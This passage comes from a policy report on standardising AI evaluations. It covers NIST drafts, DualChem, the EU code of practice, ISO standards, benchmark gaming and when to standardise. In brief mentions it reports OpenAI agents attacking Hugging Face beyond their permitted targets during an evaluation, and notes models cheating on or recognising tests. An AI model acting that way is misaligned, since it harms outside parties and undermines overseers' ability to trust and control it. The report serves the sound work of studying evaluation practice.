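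They then used the system to audit about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks.

- For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing.
- Where a developer and an outside tester had both reported a result, the outsiders had filled in 16.6% of the settings and the developers none.
- Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark.
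- Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than 5% in about half of cases.

These figures probably overstate how much developers conceal. Reuel and colleagues used databases compiled by software and volunteers, so a setting that a developer published in a long PDF might count as missing. The results reported by several organisations may also be unusual, since people are more likely to repeat a test when they doubt the first score. Even so, a reader who wants to check a published score usually has neither the settings nor a second result to compare it with.

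Evaluation Cards have no compulsory fields. Reuel and colleagues chose this because people have rarely adopted reporting schemes that required them to fill in new forms, but it also lets a developer leave blank the fields that would reflect badly on it. The cards also leave out most decisions made before the final test, because published reports rarely include them. If a team tried 20 prompts and reported the best, its card might include that prompt and omit the other 19. Reuel and colleagues would leave such matters to preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before they collect data.

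### Guidance on automated tests

NIST released AI 800-2, its draft on automated benchmarks, on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. The draft's three parts cover choosing a benchmark to suit an objective, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. It is for technical staff at companies that build, buy or test AI, and it covers agents as well as language models. NIST asked commenters which of the practices were established and which were only emerging. The International Network was still citing the draft in July.

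The draft also covers the limits of automated benchmarks, which Smith (2026) summarises in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*. They suit tasks that are structured, verifiable and stable over time, but are less suited to tasks that are subjective, change over time or involve people. They would therefore suit the tax office's software repairs better than an assistant that helps confused taxpayers, because the assistant's success depends partly on how people respond to it.

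Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) presents findings on whether agents behave reliably. Reliability matters to a guide on benchmarks because an average score can hide it. One agent might repair the same 60 of 100 faults every day, while another has a 60% chance of repairing each fault on any given day. Both average 60%, but users could learn which faults to give the first agent and could not predict which ones the second would repair.

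In February 2026 NIST added a publication on statistics, AI 800-3, which explains how to calculate the two quantities that the tax office's 64% could stand for: the score on these questions and the likely score on similar ones. Suppose the office ran its model ten times on each of the 100 faults, and the model repaired the same 64 every time. Its score on those faults would be 64% with no visible uncertainty. Its likely score on similar faults would still be uncertain by about 9 points either way, because the office sampled only 100 faults. If the office treated the runs as 1,000 separate results, it would report a margin of 3 points, which is wrong for both quantities.

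NIST recommends considering generalised linear mixed models, which estimate how much of the variation in results comes from the questions and how much from other sources, such as repeated runs. In NIST's tests on 22 leading AI models and three benchmarks, this method in many cases measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. Jamison (2026) notes in *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations* that the benefit depends on specifying the statistical model correctly. A small testing company may not employ anyone who can do that.

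The International Network based its July guide on NIST's draft and wrote it for third-party evaluators, who work for neither the developer nor the buyer. The guide covers existing tests, but not how to build new ones or interpret the results. It is more detailed than the NIST announcement about what testers may vary. They should always score every model's output by the same rules, but whether they should also use the same prompts depends on their purpose. If the tax office wants to know what each model can do at its best, it may write a different prompt for each one, but it must put every repair through the same checks.

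The guide also advises testers on ways a score can mislead. They should compare a sample of automatic grades with human judgement and read transcripts for signs that the model cheated or recognised the test. They should also record which company served the model, because two companies can run the same model with different settings and one version may be noticeably worse.

The International Network admits it doesn't know which of these steps a tester with little money should put first, or whether a cheaper version of a test counts as good practice. This is a serious gap in a guide for small testing companies, because two companies could both claim to follow it after doing quite different amounts of work.

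### From artificial intelligence to "super intelligence"

The NIST centre behind much of this guidance began as the AI Safety Institute. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026. The 2026 name matches the wording of Executive Order 14434, which tells federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". President Trump's administration issued the order on 29 September 2026, according to National Law Review's *FDA Publishes Update on Use of “Super Intelligence” in Human Foods Program* (2026).

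The change of term from "AI" to "super intelligence" (SI) kept the existing legal definition, which NIH's *USG Policy for the use of Super Intelligence* (2026) reproduces. Any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals set by people can qualify, so a spam filter could count as super intelligence. A NIST document about SI therefore covers the same systems as an earlier one about AI. The new term makes a shared vocabulary harder to achieve, because researchers elsewhere use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than any person.

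### Custom tests and trials with people

In August 2026 NIST published a draft with a much wider scope, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The framework applies to many kinds of AI, including agents, and aims to assess what happens when people use a system. An organisation follows four stages to design an assessment for its own goals. The assessment combines "events" and "tools", which produce data on "blocks" related to whatever the organisation wants to measure. For the tax office, an event might be a month in which programmers use the model on new faults, and it might produce data on both repair quality and time saved.

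The draft gives organisations a common way to plan, which suits the field because a carmaker and a tax office, for example, need different evidence. It doesn't make results comparable, since even two tax offices could follow all four stages and still choose different faults, time limits and measures of success. NIST took comments on the draft until 6 October and asked, among other things, whether the framework was flexible enough and whether it left out any kind of testing.

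CAISSI released the draft on uplift, NIST SP 2400-801, on 24 November 2026. NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027, so testers will not have a final version before then.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, which appeared in May, had already proposed a detailed structure for this kind of guidance, borrowing from medicine, economics, psychology and software engineering. It groups its guidelines under four kinds of validity that William Shadish and colleagues set out in a 2002 textbook, and adds a fifth principle on transparency, repeatability and verification.

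| Kind of validity | What the tester must be able to show |
|---|---|
| Statistical | The trial had enough people to detect the effect |
| Internal | The AI caused the difference between the groups |
| Construct | The tasks represent the ability in question |
| External | The result would hold for other people, places and models |

A trial can do well on one of these and badly on another. Hong and colleagues assigned people at random, which helps internal validity, but had too few participants to detect a moderate effect. Guidance on uplift trials must therefore cover how to recruit people and keep the groups apart, which guidance on question sets does not need to do, as well as everything that can go wrong with the model.

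### Official tests with withheld questions

NIST has also started to run tests itself. In July it launched its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which grades models on data that only NIST supplies (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, developers can't see the test data in advance, and NIST is starting with models that process images as well as text.

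NIST has long tested companies' face recognition software by running it on photographs the companies have never seen. Developers therefore can't train on the test photographs, and every result comes from the same tester using the same procedure. The disadvantage is that outsiders can't check the test for faults, so the public has to trust NIST to find them. OpenAI could show that SWE-bench Pro had unfair tasks because the tasks it audited were public, and other programmers could check its examples.

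Test questions are also harder to keep secret with commercial language models than with face recognition software. If a developer won't hand over its model, a tester has to send the questions to the developer's computers. The questions stay secret only if the developer agrees not to keep them or use them in training.

The centre's first benchmark with Scale AI, DualChem, also uses withheld questions. The government chose chemistry, and experts wrote the questions. Earlier chemistry tests had mostly used plainly harmful requests. DualChem's questions cover processes that could be used for good or harm, such as ways to synthesise a protein.

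Besides accuracy, Scale examined whether models decline risky questions. The models' assessments of how dangerous a question was often differed from experts', and the models usually answered even when they had identified the information as potentially harmful. Scale's researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but FedScoop reports that they found no such relationship. DualChem therefore partly tests how models tend to behave as well as what they know, although its questions are much simpler than the situations in an automated audit.

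Scale developed DualChem under a research agreement with the government and hopes to build similar tests in other fields. It sells evaluation services, so it would benefit if DualChem's format became standard. That is a reason to want an independent check on whether DualChem scores predict what a novice could do, though it doesn't make the benchmark worse.

### The law and formal standards

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". When the Act became law in 2024, hardly any such protocols existed. The EU published a code of practice in July 2025 to help companies comply until formal standards arrive.

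The code is voluntary, but a company that signs it can use it to show that it meets the law, and one that doesn't must show this another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused. The code's chapter on safety and security lists suitable methods, including question sets, red-teaming and human uplift studies, but doesn't require any particular one. The International Network notes that Appendix 3 of the chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

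The code sets standards for the evidence but lets the company choose the format. The tax office's 49% and 64% could both come from internally valid, reproducible tests, and the code wouldn't determine which figure to use. The requirement for external validity could still discourage companies from using convenient formats. A developer that relied only on biology questions would have to explain why the results apply to a novice in a laboratory, and the trial by Hong and colleagues would make that difficult. The requirement's effect will depend on how strictly the EU's AI Office assesses such explanations.

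Formal standards have developed more slowly. A January 2026 NIST report lists testing methods and metrics among the areas where AI standards are urgently needed. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) develops its AI standards jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). An ISO project usually goes from a proposal through working and committee drafts to votes by national members, which often takes several years.

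In 2022, ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC TS 4213, a specification for measuring the performance of classifiers, which are programs that sort things into categories. It covers measures such as accuracy, which a computer can calculate from a list of right and wrong answers. In 2025 they added ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, an overview of AI testing. Other parts of that series were then in development, including one on red-teaming and one on systems that produce text in response to a prompt. "TS" stands for technical specification, a document that ISO can publish before its members are ready to agree on a full international standard.

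In Europe, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards to support the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Once the EU has formally accepted a standard, a company that follows it can presume that it meets the corresponding part of the law. The projects include one on accuracy and robustness and separate ones on evaluating computer vision and language processing. Work has been slow, and the first standard to reach public enquiry, the stage at which national bodies comment and vote, did so in October 2025. It covers quality management, meaning how a company organises its work, and deals only indirectly with how to test a model.

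### A proposed common threshold

None of these documents sets a score at which every developer must stop or add safeguards. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published at the end of November 2026, proposes shared capability thresholds. It suggests perplexity, alongside other evaluations, as the most promising basis for them.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If P is the probability that the model gives to a whole passage, and n is the number of tokens in it, then:

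Perplexity = (1 ÷ P)^(1/n)

A perplexity of 8 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. A computer can calculate perplexity for any text, and the measure has no obvious ceiling like 100% on a benchmark. This makes it attractive for tracking progress over many years.

However, developers would have to agree on more than the formula. Suppose two models each give a passage a probability of 1 in 2³⁰, but one splits it into 10 tokens and the other into 15. The first has a perplexity of 2³, or 8, and the second 2², or 4, although they predicted the passage equally well. A standard could remove this problem by measuring perplexity per letter instead of per token. Developers would also have to agree on the text and keep it out of training data.

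Even a perfectly standardised perplexity measure would not show whether a model deceives people or could help a novice make a weapon. OpenAI wants to use perplexity to determine when a model has reached a threshold, and would then focus on whether people can still monitor the model well enough to go further. This division is sensible, but monitorability is much harder to measure than perplexity, so developers could agree on the perplexity that triggers a safety check before they agree on how to carry out the check.

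### Which formats came first

The order of all this work follows how easily a computer can score each format.

| Format | Shared software | NIST drafts | International Network's guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatically scored questions | EleutherAI's package, HELM, Inspect | January 2026 | Covered |
| Agent tasks | Inspect | January 2026, and more generally August | Out of scope |
| Human uplift trials | None of these packages | November 2026 | Out of scope |
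| Tests of tendencies | Inspect, through Petri | August 2026, in general terms | Out of scope |
| Open-world evaluations | None of these packages | August 2026, in general terms | Out of scope |

The International Network says many of its recommendations also apply to agents, and directs readers to other work on the formats it leaves out, including RAND's suggestions for uplift studies. It chose to cover automated tests because new testing companies will probably run these first. NIST described them as useful when an organisation is short of time, expertise or money. Neither body claimed that automated tests are the most valid method, so the early appearance of these tests in official guidance is not evidence of greater validity.

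The Network's own guide contains the best argument for worrying about this order. It warns that automation favours what a machine can score, and advises testers to decide deliberately whether to automate at all. But it gives detailed instructions for automated tests and only references for the rest. A company may take the warning seriously and still choose automated tests because they come with instructions.

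NIST's later drafts partly correct this imbalance. The uplift draft is a separate document on human trials, published about ten months after the one on automated benchmarks. NIST had said in January that it expected to write about further types of evaluation, so it seems to have planned the sequence from the start. The TEVV-Athlon draft covers more formats, but each organisation designs its own assessment. Two organisations testing for deception, for example, would share a procedure only if they agreed on one themselves.

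The official tests have been corrected less than the guidance. CAISSI and Scale released DualChem, a question set meant to provide information about uplift, a month before the centre published its draft on how to evaluate uplift. An agency that needs an answer quickly can therefore use a finished benchmark, but it has only draft guidance for running a trial.

Tests of how models tend to behave have had the least official attention. But in one of the most serious incidents of 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation that was not designed to test whether they would go beyond the targets they had permission to attack. PYMNTS reports that the incident reinforced calls for more realistic testing environments, but the programme NIST launched in July begins with models that interpret images.

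## The costs of standardising early and of waiting

Most evaluation standards that existed by late 2026 were voluntary and covered tests that a computer can score. Governments could make some of them compulsory or wait for better methods. Standardising too early can push developers, funders and regulators towards a weak test, but waiting too long leaves each developer to test its models however it likes.

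### Training for the test

Developers are already tempted to train models for popular benchmarks. The temptation is stronger if a model must pass a test before it can go on sale, and a developer may also release whichever version happens to score best.

In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote more than 1,000 new problems to match GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Several families of models did worse on the new problems, which suggests that their developers had trained them on the old ones or on close copies. The leading models of the time did about equally well on both sets. In April 2025 a version of Llama 4 that Meta had tuned for conversation ranked second in Chatbot Arena. The version Meta released to the public ranked about 30 places lower.

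When a fixed test is compulsory, companies can learn to prepare their products for it. Carmakers in Europe did this with the laboratory cycle used to measure fuel use. According to the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, new cars emitted about 9% more carbon dioxide on the road than in the official test in 2001, and about 42% more in 2015. The EU began to replace the test in 2017.

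New or secret questions can make it harder to tune a model to a test, but a developer can still train it for the format. For car emissions, European regulators added a different kind of test, which measures some pollutants while the car drives on public roads. Waiting to standardise wouldn't prevent tuning either, since Meta had reason to tune a model for Chatbot Arena even though it was an unofficial leaderboard.

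### Money and staff

A compulsory test can also use up the resources for other tests. Suppose a company has 1,000 hours for testing before a launch and plans to spend 400 on question sets, 300 on agent tasks and 300 on a small study with people. A new rule then requires a set of questions that takes 800 hours to run properly. With the remaining 200 hours, the company runs a few agent tasks and drops the study with people. If other companies do the same, the specialists who run these studies will find other work, and the next study will be harder to organise.

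An older NIST paper on the economics of standards describes this danger for technologies in general. Standardising can make an industry more efficient while a technology lasts, but it can also keep the technology in use too long by discouraging investment in its successor. *Invisible Hands Versus Invisible Advisors* (Greenstein, 1994), a review of research on networks of compatible products, gives the example of FM radio, which grew more slowly because AM radio already existed.

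Greenstein also describes standards that encouraged innovation. Stable rules for telephone transmission hastened the development of fax machines and modems, because companies knew exactly what their products had to connect to. A shared log format could help AI evaluation in the same way, because people could build new analysis tools that work with everyone's results. A compulsory question set is more likely to hold back innovation, as AM radio did.

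Funders can limit the damage from standardising early by continuing to pay for research on rival methods, much as the yearly contest for translation metrics ensured that tested alternatives to BLEU were available.

### When a pass counts as proof

People may treat a pass on an official test as proof of safety. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024), the UK's AI Security Institute judged the science "too nascent" for independent evaluations to certify that a model is safe. Its testers had a long way to go before they could claim to have found everything a determined attacker could get a model to do. The institute also warned against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone, because they don't mirror real use.

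The institute was trying out three levels of testing, starting with quick automated tests. Worrying results would lead to manual testing, and then perhaps to attacks by experts or a human uplift study. This saves time, but a dangerous model that passes the quick tests may never reach the thorough ones. The institute said it was still an open question how well the results at one level predict those at the next.

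The value of a pass depends on how many dangerous models the test misses. Suppose 10 of 100 models are dangerous, and a quick test catches 8 of them without failing any harmless ones. It passes 92 models, of which 2 are dangerous, or about 2%. If developers learn to train for the test and it then catches only 4, it passes 96 models, of which 6 are dangerous, or about 6%. A buyer would see the same certificate in both cases. Testers can't easily measure how many dangerous models the test misses, because they would need a set of models they already knew were dangerous.

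The institute still wanted outsiders to test models. Outside testers can check a company's claims without the company's conflict of interest, help it improve its safeguards and warn governments about new dangers. The institute also hoped to define in advance which results would show that a model had crossed a danger threshold. It objected to certificates of safety but supported the testing that might one day justify them.

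The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 doesn't suggest that the science had become ready for certificates. It reports that the institute found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested, although some took its experts much longer than others.

A certificate could make a narrower claim, for example that a named tester followed a named procedure and didn't find a particular danger. That claim would be accurate, but a company could still advertise the certificate as proof of safety.

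### Who writes the rule

Standards committees usually rely on volunteers. Large companies can spare trained engineers for this work, and Greenstein explains that these engineers tend to write standards that suit their employers. Users are scattered and often lack the technical knowledge to take part. Experienced members can also take a proposal to whichever committee is most likely to favour it. Because committees work by consensus, they tend to build on existing technology.

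A large AI developer could support standardising an expensive test that its smaller rivals can't afford. A $500,000 test is a minor expense for a company that spent $500 million training a model, but it could stop a university from releasing one.

Greenstein says that engineers' professional ethics and competition lawyers often keep such behaviour in check. Knut Blind, a German economist, writes in a working paper for the British innovation foundation Nesta that standards promote innovation under certain conditions, such as an open process for writing them, but that few studies have measured the effect.

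Large companies also shape tests when there is no committee. OpenAI chose the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and its rivals then reported scores on them. A formal committee at least has voting rules and a stage when outsiders can object.

### Political choices in technical language

Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, argue that describing evaluations as "standards", meaning formal standards, gives them unearned authority. In most fields, people agree on a standard and then test whether products meet it. In AI, a company or research group often publishes a test before anyone has agreed what a good result would be, and policymakers then treat the test as the standard.

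Standardising a scoring method early can hide decisions about whose safety counts. Suppose a safety test has 900 harmful requests in English and 100 in Swahili, and a model refuses 95% of the English requests but only 60% of the Swahili ones. It scores 91.5% if every request counts equally, and 77.5% if each language does. No statistical method can determine which weighting is right, because that depends on how much protection Swahili speakers should get.

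Abdu and Jacobs think this use of language also shifts power to AI companies. A company that writes a child safety test can present itself as an authority on the subject, even if it has consulted few people who work with children. They also cite the ARC Prize Foundation, which described benchmarks as "both technical tools and diplomatic levers" and linked them to US competition with China.

The claim that AI testing is immature can also serve a company's interests. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a US Senate subcommittee that the science of testing AI was in its infancy compared with the testing of aeroplanes and cars, and he asked for more funding for measurement. Abdu and Jacobs read this as an argument for delaying regulation and relying on technical experts, many of whom work for AI companies. But the UK institute, which did not sell models, reached a similar conclusion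 about the science. The claim can be true even if companies benefit from it, but their interest in it is a good reason not to let them decide when the science is ready.

They doubt that making evaluations more like formal standards would be enough. They want experts on each harm and people affected by AI systems to help decide what the systems should achieve before anyone chooses a test. This would make the political choices easier to see, but it would take time. Companies began to form private standards groups around the 1980s partly because a small group with similar interests can agree faster.

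The criticism also applies more to decisions that depend heavily on how much risk people will accept, such as where to set a pass mark, than to decisions such as which formula to use for a standard error.

### When a law names a test

Scale AI released SWE-bench Pro in September 2025, and by July 2026 OpenAI had judged about 30% of its tasks to be broken. A parliament that began writing the benchmark into law on the day of its release might still have been debating the bill by then. Once the bill had passed, replacing the benchmark would have required another law, and companies that did well on the old benchmark would have had reason to object.

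Laws can also keep a poor test in use for many years. The EU made no major changes to its old car test after the 1990s, while the gap between laboratory and road results grew.

Legislators can avoid naming a test by stating a general requirement and leaving the details to a technical document, as the EU did in the AI Act. The document is easier to revise than the law, but companies can't use it until it is finished.

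### Acting before the facts are in

The economist Paul David, who told the story of QWERTY, discussed the timing of government action in *Some new standards for the economics of standardization in the information age* (1987). When a technology is new, few people have committed to any version of it, so a government can change the outcome with a modest subsidy or a large order. But nobody yet knows which version is best, and by the time the government finds out, too many people may depend on the leading version for a modest effort to make a difference. David compared a government in the early period to a blind giant because it has great power but can't see where to use it.

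In Arthur's model, this power fades because the subsidy needed to attract each new user to the trailing technology grows with its rival's lead. David added that a government's choice can create "angry orphans", people who invested in the losing technology and are left with equipment or skills that few others share.

He thought governments should often try to keep the contest open, for example by supporting a version that has fallen behind, and pay for research on which version is better, rather than pick a winner early. This delays the benefits of a shared standard, so it makes sense only if the research is likely to produce useful results soon.

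Suppose a government must choose between two evaluation formats and has no idea which is better. Over the next five years, standardising on the better format would bring benefits of 10 units a year, standardising on the worse one 4, and having no standard 2. A year of research would have either a 90% or a 60% chance of identifying the better format.

| Policy | Total if research is 90% reliable | Total if research is 60% reliable |
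|---|---|---|
| Choose now and never change | 35.0 | 35.0 |
| Wait a year, then choose | 39.6 | 32.4 |
| Choose now, and switch after a year if research favours the other format | 44.6 | 37.4 |

Waiting is better than a permanent choice if the research is reliable, and worse if it isn't. Choosing now and switching later is the best policy in both columns, because even a random choice brings average benefits of 7 in the first year, compared with 2 for having no standard. The table assumes that switching costs nothing, but with 90% reliable research, this policy is still better than waiting as long as a switch costs less than 10, because the government would switch only half the time.

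The example also assumes that choosing a standard doesn't affect the research. If funders stop paying for research on the other format once the government has chosen, the research might be only 60% reliable instead of 90%. Choosing early would then bring 37.4, less than the 39.6 from waiting. The case for choosing early depends on whether people keep studying the rejected format and how easily they can switch to it.

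### What a survey of German companies found

Blind, Petersen and Riillo (2017), in *The impact of standards and regulation on innovation in uncertain markets*, studied how formal standards and government regulation were related to innovation efficiency, which is broadly how much innovation a company gets for its effort and money. They used the German part of the Community Innovation Survey, in which companies across the EU report on their new products and processes. Whether each relationship was positive or negative depended on how uncertain the market was.

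| | Low market uncertainty | High market uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Formal standards | Lower innovation efficiency | Higher innovation efficiency |
| Regulation | Higher innovation efficiency | Lower innovation efficiency |

Blind and colleagues had reasoned from two ideas, information asymmetry and regulatory capture. Information asymmetry here means that companies know more about a market than the regulator does. This gap is probably widest when a market is changing quickly, so a regulator is more likely to write a bad rule, while companies can pool their knowledge in a standard. Regulatory capture means that companies bend rules to their own advantage. Established companies in a settled market may find it easier to use standards this way.

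Standards in general can also have mixed effects. Foucart and Li, in *Role of Technology Standards in Product Innovation*, note that companies can learn from the knowledge and good practice that a standard records, but they cite research suggesting that standards can create monopolies and reduce variety.

There are several reasons not to rely on the German results for AI evaluation. They do weaken the assumption that standards always hold back innovation in young industries, and they might seem to favour voluntary standards over regulation for now, since AI is an uncertain market by most definitions.

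They concern companies that innovate in their own products, whereas a premature evaluation standard would mainly hold back people who invent tests. Uncertainty about a market also differs from uncertainty about measurement, since a company may be sure of its customers and still not know whether a test is valid. And a rule that made innovation less efficient might still be worth having if it kept a dangerous model off the market.

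The EU's official standards don't fit neatly into either row of the table, because they are nominally voluntary, but a provider that follows them is presumed to comply with the AI Act.

The German study also doesn't compare early standards with late ones. *Impact of Industry Conditions on Innovation* reports that other researchers have often described the harm from acting too early or too late, but nobody had systematically studied how timing affects innovation.

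### What waiting costs

Without a shared method, buyers can't tell whether two scores differ because of the models or the tests. Others could repeat the tests later if testers recorded every setting, but most testers don't. Once a developer withdraws a model, no one outside the company can retest it with a better method, so a government that wants to know how fast AI is improving may permanently lack comparable scores for that model.

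Waiting might not lead testers to a common method. Greenstein explains that when a market has many small users, they all benefit from a standard but none has much reason to organise one, so it can come too late or not at all. Groups of testers may also become locked in to their own methods. Makers of the Unix operating system formed two rival groups that each promoted their own standard, though Greenstein thought users' needs didn't differ enough to justify both.

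A developer also has more freedom to choose flattering tests. Suppose two models are equally good, so chance decides which one scores higher on each of ten benchmarks. Each developer then has a 95% chance that its model will lead on at least three. It can therefore nearly always publish a table of three benchmarks that its model wins, with every number correct.

Developers can also test several versions of a model and publish only the highest score. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Shivalika Singh and colleagues reported that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on Chatbot Arena before it launched Llama 4. Chatbot Arena's operators disputed parts of the paper's analysis. If 27 versions are equally good, the highest score will on average be about two standard errors too high. Requiring developers to report every version they tested would deal with this problem without changing the test.

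### Auditors without agreed rules

On 29 September 2026 the leaders of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers to describe how they use outsiders to assess catastrophic risks, but doesn't oblige them to hire any. The EU's code of practice generally calls for outside evaluation of the most capable models, but allows exceptions, including when a company has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none.

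An auditor needs a standard to check a company against. Suppose a company says its model can't repair more than 60% of a set of software faults, and two auditors test the claim on the tax office's 100 faults. One uses the plain harness, gets 49% and accepts the claim. The other uses the richer harness, gets 64% and rejects it. If neither auditor broke a rule, the company can hire the first one next time.

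Financial auditing suggests how this could go wrong. US law began to require audited accounts from listed companies in the 1930s, before the profession had agreed on everything an auditor should check. In 1938 investigators discovered that the drug company McKesson & Robbins had invented about $19 million of its assets. As was common practice, its auditors had looked at the paperwork without inspecting the goods. The next year the profession told auditors to observe stock counts and confirm debts with debtors.

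An AI auditor who reads only the developer's own test results would be in a similar position. But the profession might have taken longer to improve its rules if lawmakers had waited for better ones, because the scandal showed where existing audits were failing. Audits can help to produce the standards they need, though some audits will be bad in the meantime.

### Europe's late standards

In May 2023 the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems by April 2025. Most of those rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The bodies missed the deadline, and their first draft reached public enquiry only in October 2025. The next month the Commission proposed to postpone the rules, largely because the standards companies needed in order to comply were not ready.

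The change became law on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules for uses such as hiring and lending were due to apply, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months. The rules for AI in products such as machinery now apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

The delay has drawbacks for individuals as well as for companies. If an inaccurate hiring system rejects someone in early 2027, that person will not have the protection the Act originally promised by then. But if the EU had kept the original date, companies would have had to work out for themselves what "an appropriate level of accuracy" meant, and small companies would have struggled most.

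Missing standards also affect who checks a product. Under the Act, the maker of certain biometric systems can assess its own product if it follows the official standards in full. If those standards don't exist, it must hire an outside body, which would then have more work and less guidance on how to do it.

A late standard can also be rushed. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to speed up the most delayed work, including skipping a final vote if the public enquiry had gone well. This gives national members fewer chances to object. The EU could therefore face some of the problems of both late and premature standards.

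### Which harms people can undo

Some of these harms stop soon after people notice them, while others continue for years or can't be reversed.

| Harm | How people could correct it | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| **From standardising early** | | |
| Developers train for the test | Change the questions or add another kind of test | Misleading old scores |
| Money and staff leave rival methods | Fund the methods again | Years of lost skills and evidence |
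| People treat a pass as proof of safety | Withdraw the certificate | Any harm the model has done |
| Large companies shape the rule | Reopen it with a wider committee | Opposition from those who benefit |
| A law names an outdated test | Amend the law | Costs built up during the delay |
| **From waiting** | | |
| Scores aren't comparable | Agree on a method and rerun old models | Gaps where models have been withdrawn |
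| Developers choose flattering tests | Require fuller reporting | Bad purchases already made |
| Auditors have no agreed rules | Publish rules and repeat the audits | Any harm that poor audits missed |

Standardising early and waiting can both lead to the most serious harm, so neither is always the more cautious choice. A dangerous model might reach the public because it passed a weak official test, or because nobody had agreed on a test that would have caught it. If its developer has let anyone download and run the model, nobody can take it back.

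Each year without a shared method adds roughly another year of results that people can't compare, so this loss grows fairly steadily. Lock-in gets worse as more people adopt a method, so a mistake may be much harder to correct in the fifth year than in the first. This gives governments a reason to be more careful about compulsory tests than about disclosure rules. But while everyone waits, separate groups can also become more attached to their incompatible methods, which makes a later agreement harder.

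### What nobody has measured

Much of this comparison relies on theory and evidence from other industries because researchers haven't measured how standards affect AI evaluation. In a report for NIST, *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, Lane (2026) found no formal or shared method for measuring how standards affect innovation and trust. Lane also found very little research on whether standards in general achieve their goals, and described the literature on emerging technologies such as AI as "even more scarce or nonexistent".

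She gives several reasons. People often treat publishing a standard as the goal and don't check what happens afterwards. Many products use several standards at once, so it is hard to isolate the effect of any one. Companies that adopt a voluntary standard may also already be more careful than the rest.

Lane recommends comparing what happened with what would have happened without the standard. One way to estimate the difference is to compare how adopters and non-adopters change over the same period. Suppose that in the year after a reporting standard appears, the share of test results that outsiders can repeat rises from 20% to 50% among companies that adopt it and from 15% to 35% among those that don't. The adopters improved by 30 percentage points, but the others improved by 20 without it, so the standard's estimated effect is 10 points.

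This estimate is sound only if the two groups would otherwise have improved at the same rate, which is doubtful if the most ambitious companies adopted the standard first. Researchers could get better evidence if a standard reached similar companies at different times for reasons the companies didn't control. They would also need figures from before the standard existed, which will be available only if testers kept good records.

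Repeatable results are also easier to count than the harms that worry critics most. To find out whether a standard had suppressed better tests, researchers would need to track the money and staff given to rival formats, and whether those formats predicted real-world results better than the official one. Lane suggests that evaluations using existing data can be fairly cheap, while randomised trials can be extremely expensive. For AI evaluation, much of the data on rival formats would have to come from developers, who rarely publish what they spend on testing or which tests they drop.

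## Which parts can be fixed first, and how standards stay revisable

A government can standardise an evaluation one part at a time. It could define "uplift" this year, try out a procedure for a few years, and wait for better evidence before setting a pass threshold. Researchers have studied the order in which industries standardise things, though mostly for telephones and computers.

### Before, during and after a technology's growth

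New technologies often improve slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again, so a graph of their performance looks like a stretched S. *A framework for standardization in telecommunications and information technology* (Sherif, 2001) proposed tools for deciding when to write a standard and how much detail to put in it. *Dimensions of Standards for Technological Innovation* (Ho and O’Sullivan, 2015) explains how Sherif placed standards along the curve.

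- Anticipatory standards appear when a technology is introduced. Bluetooth is an example, since devices from different makers couldn't connect until the makers had agreed how.
- Participatory standards develop alongside the first products. The V.90 modem standard replaced two incompatible designs that companies were already selling.
- Responsive standards come late and record what has already worked.

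People who write an anticipatory standard have to guess what users will need, and may include details that turn out to be irrelevant. Ho and O'Sullivan therefore recommend a narrow scope and a minimum set of features. But waiting for a responsive standard risks leaving countries with several incompatible systems, as happened with television. Many standards combine the two approaches. The GSM standard for mobile phones set out a platform for future growth, but its developers also revised it in response to market feedback.

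Standards bodies have tried to get ahead of a fast-moving technology before. Byrne and Golder write in *The diffusion of anticipatory standards* that standards bodies turned to anticipatory standards in the late 1980s, when computing was changing too quickly for them, to try to guide the market.

Ho and O'Sullivan also point out that each part of a large system can have its own curve, so two standards published in the same year may cover parts at different stages. Multiple-choice testing is probably near the flat top of its curve, since testers know its faults well and have made it cheap. Agent tasks are still improving quickly, and human uplift trials have barely started. NIST's January 2026 draft on automated benchmarks was therefore partly a responsive standard, while its November draft on uplift was closer to an anticipatory one and has more reason to stay short. But people can usually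 tell where a technology was on its curve only afterwards, and a new idea could start multiple-choice testing improving again.

### What different types of standard do to innovation

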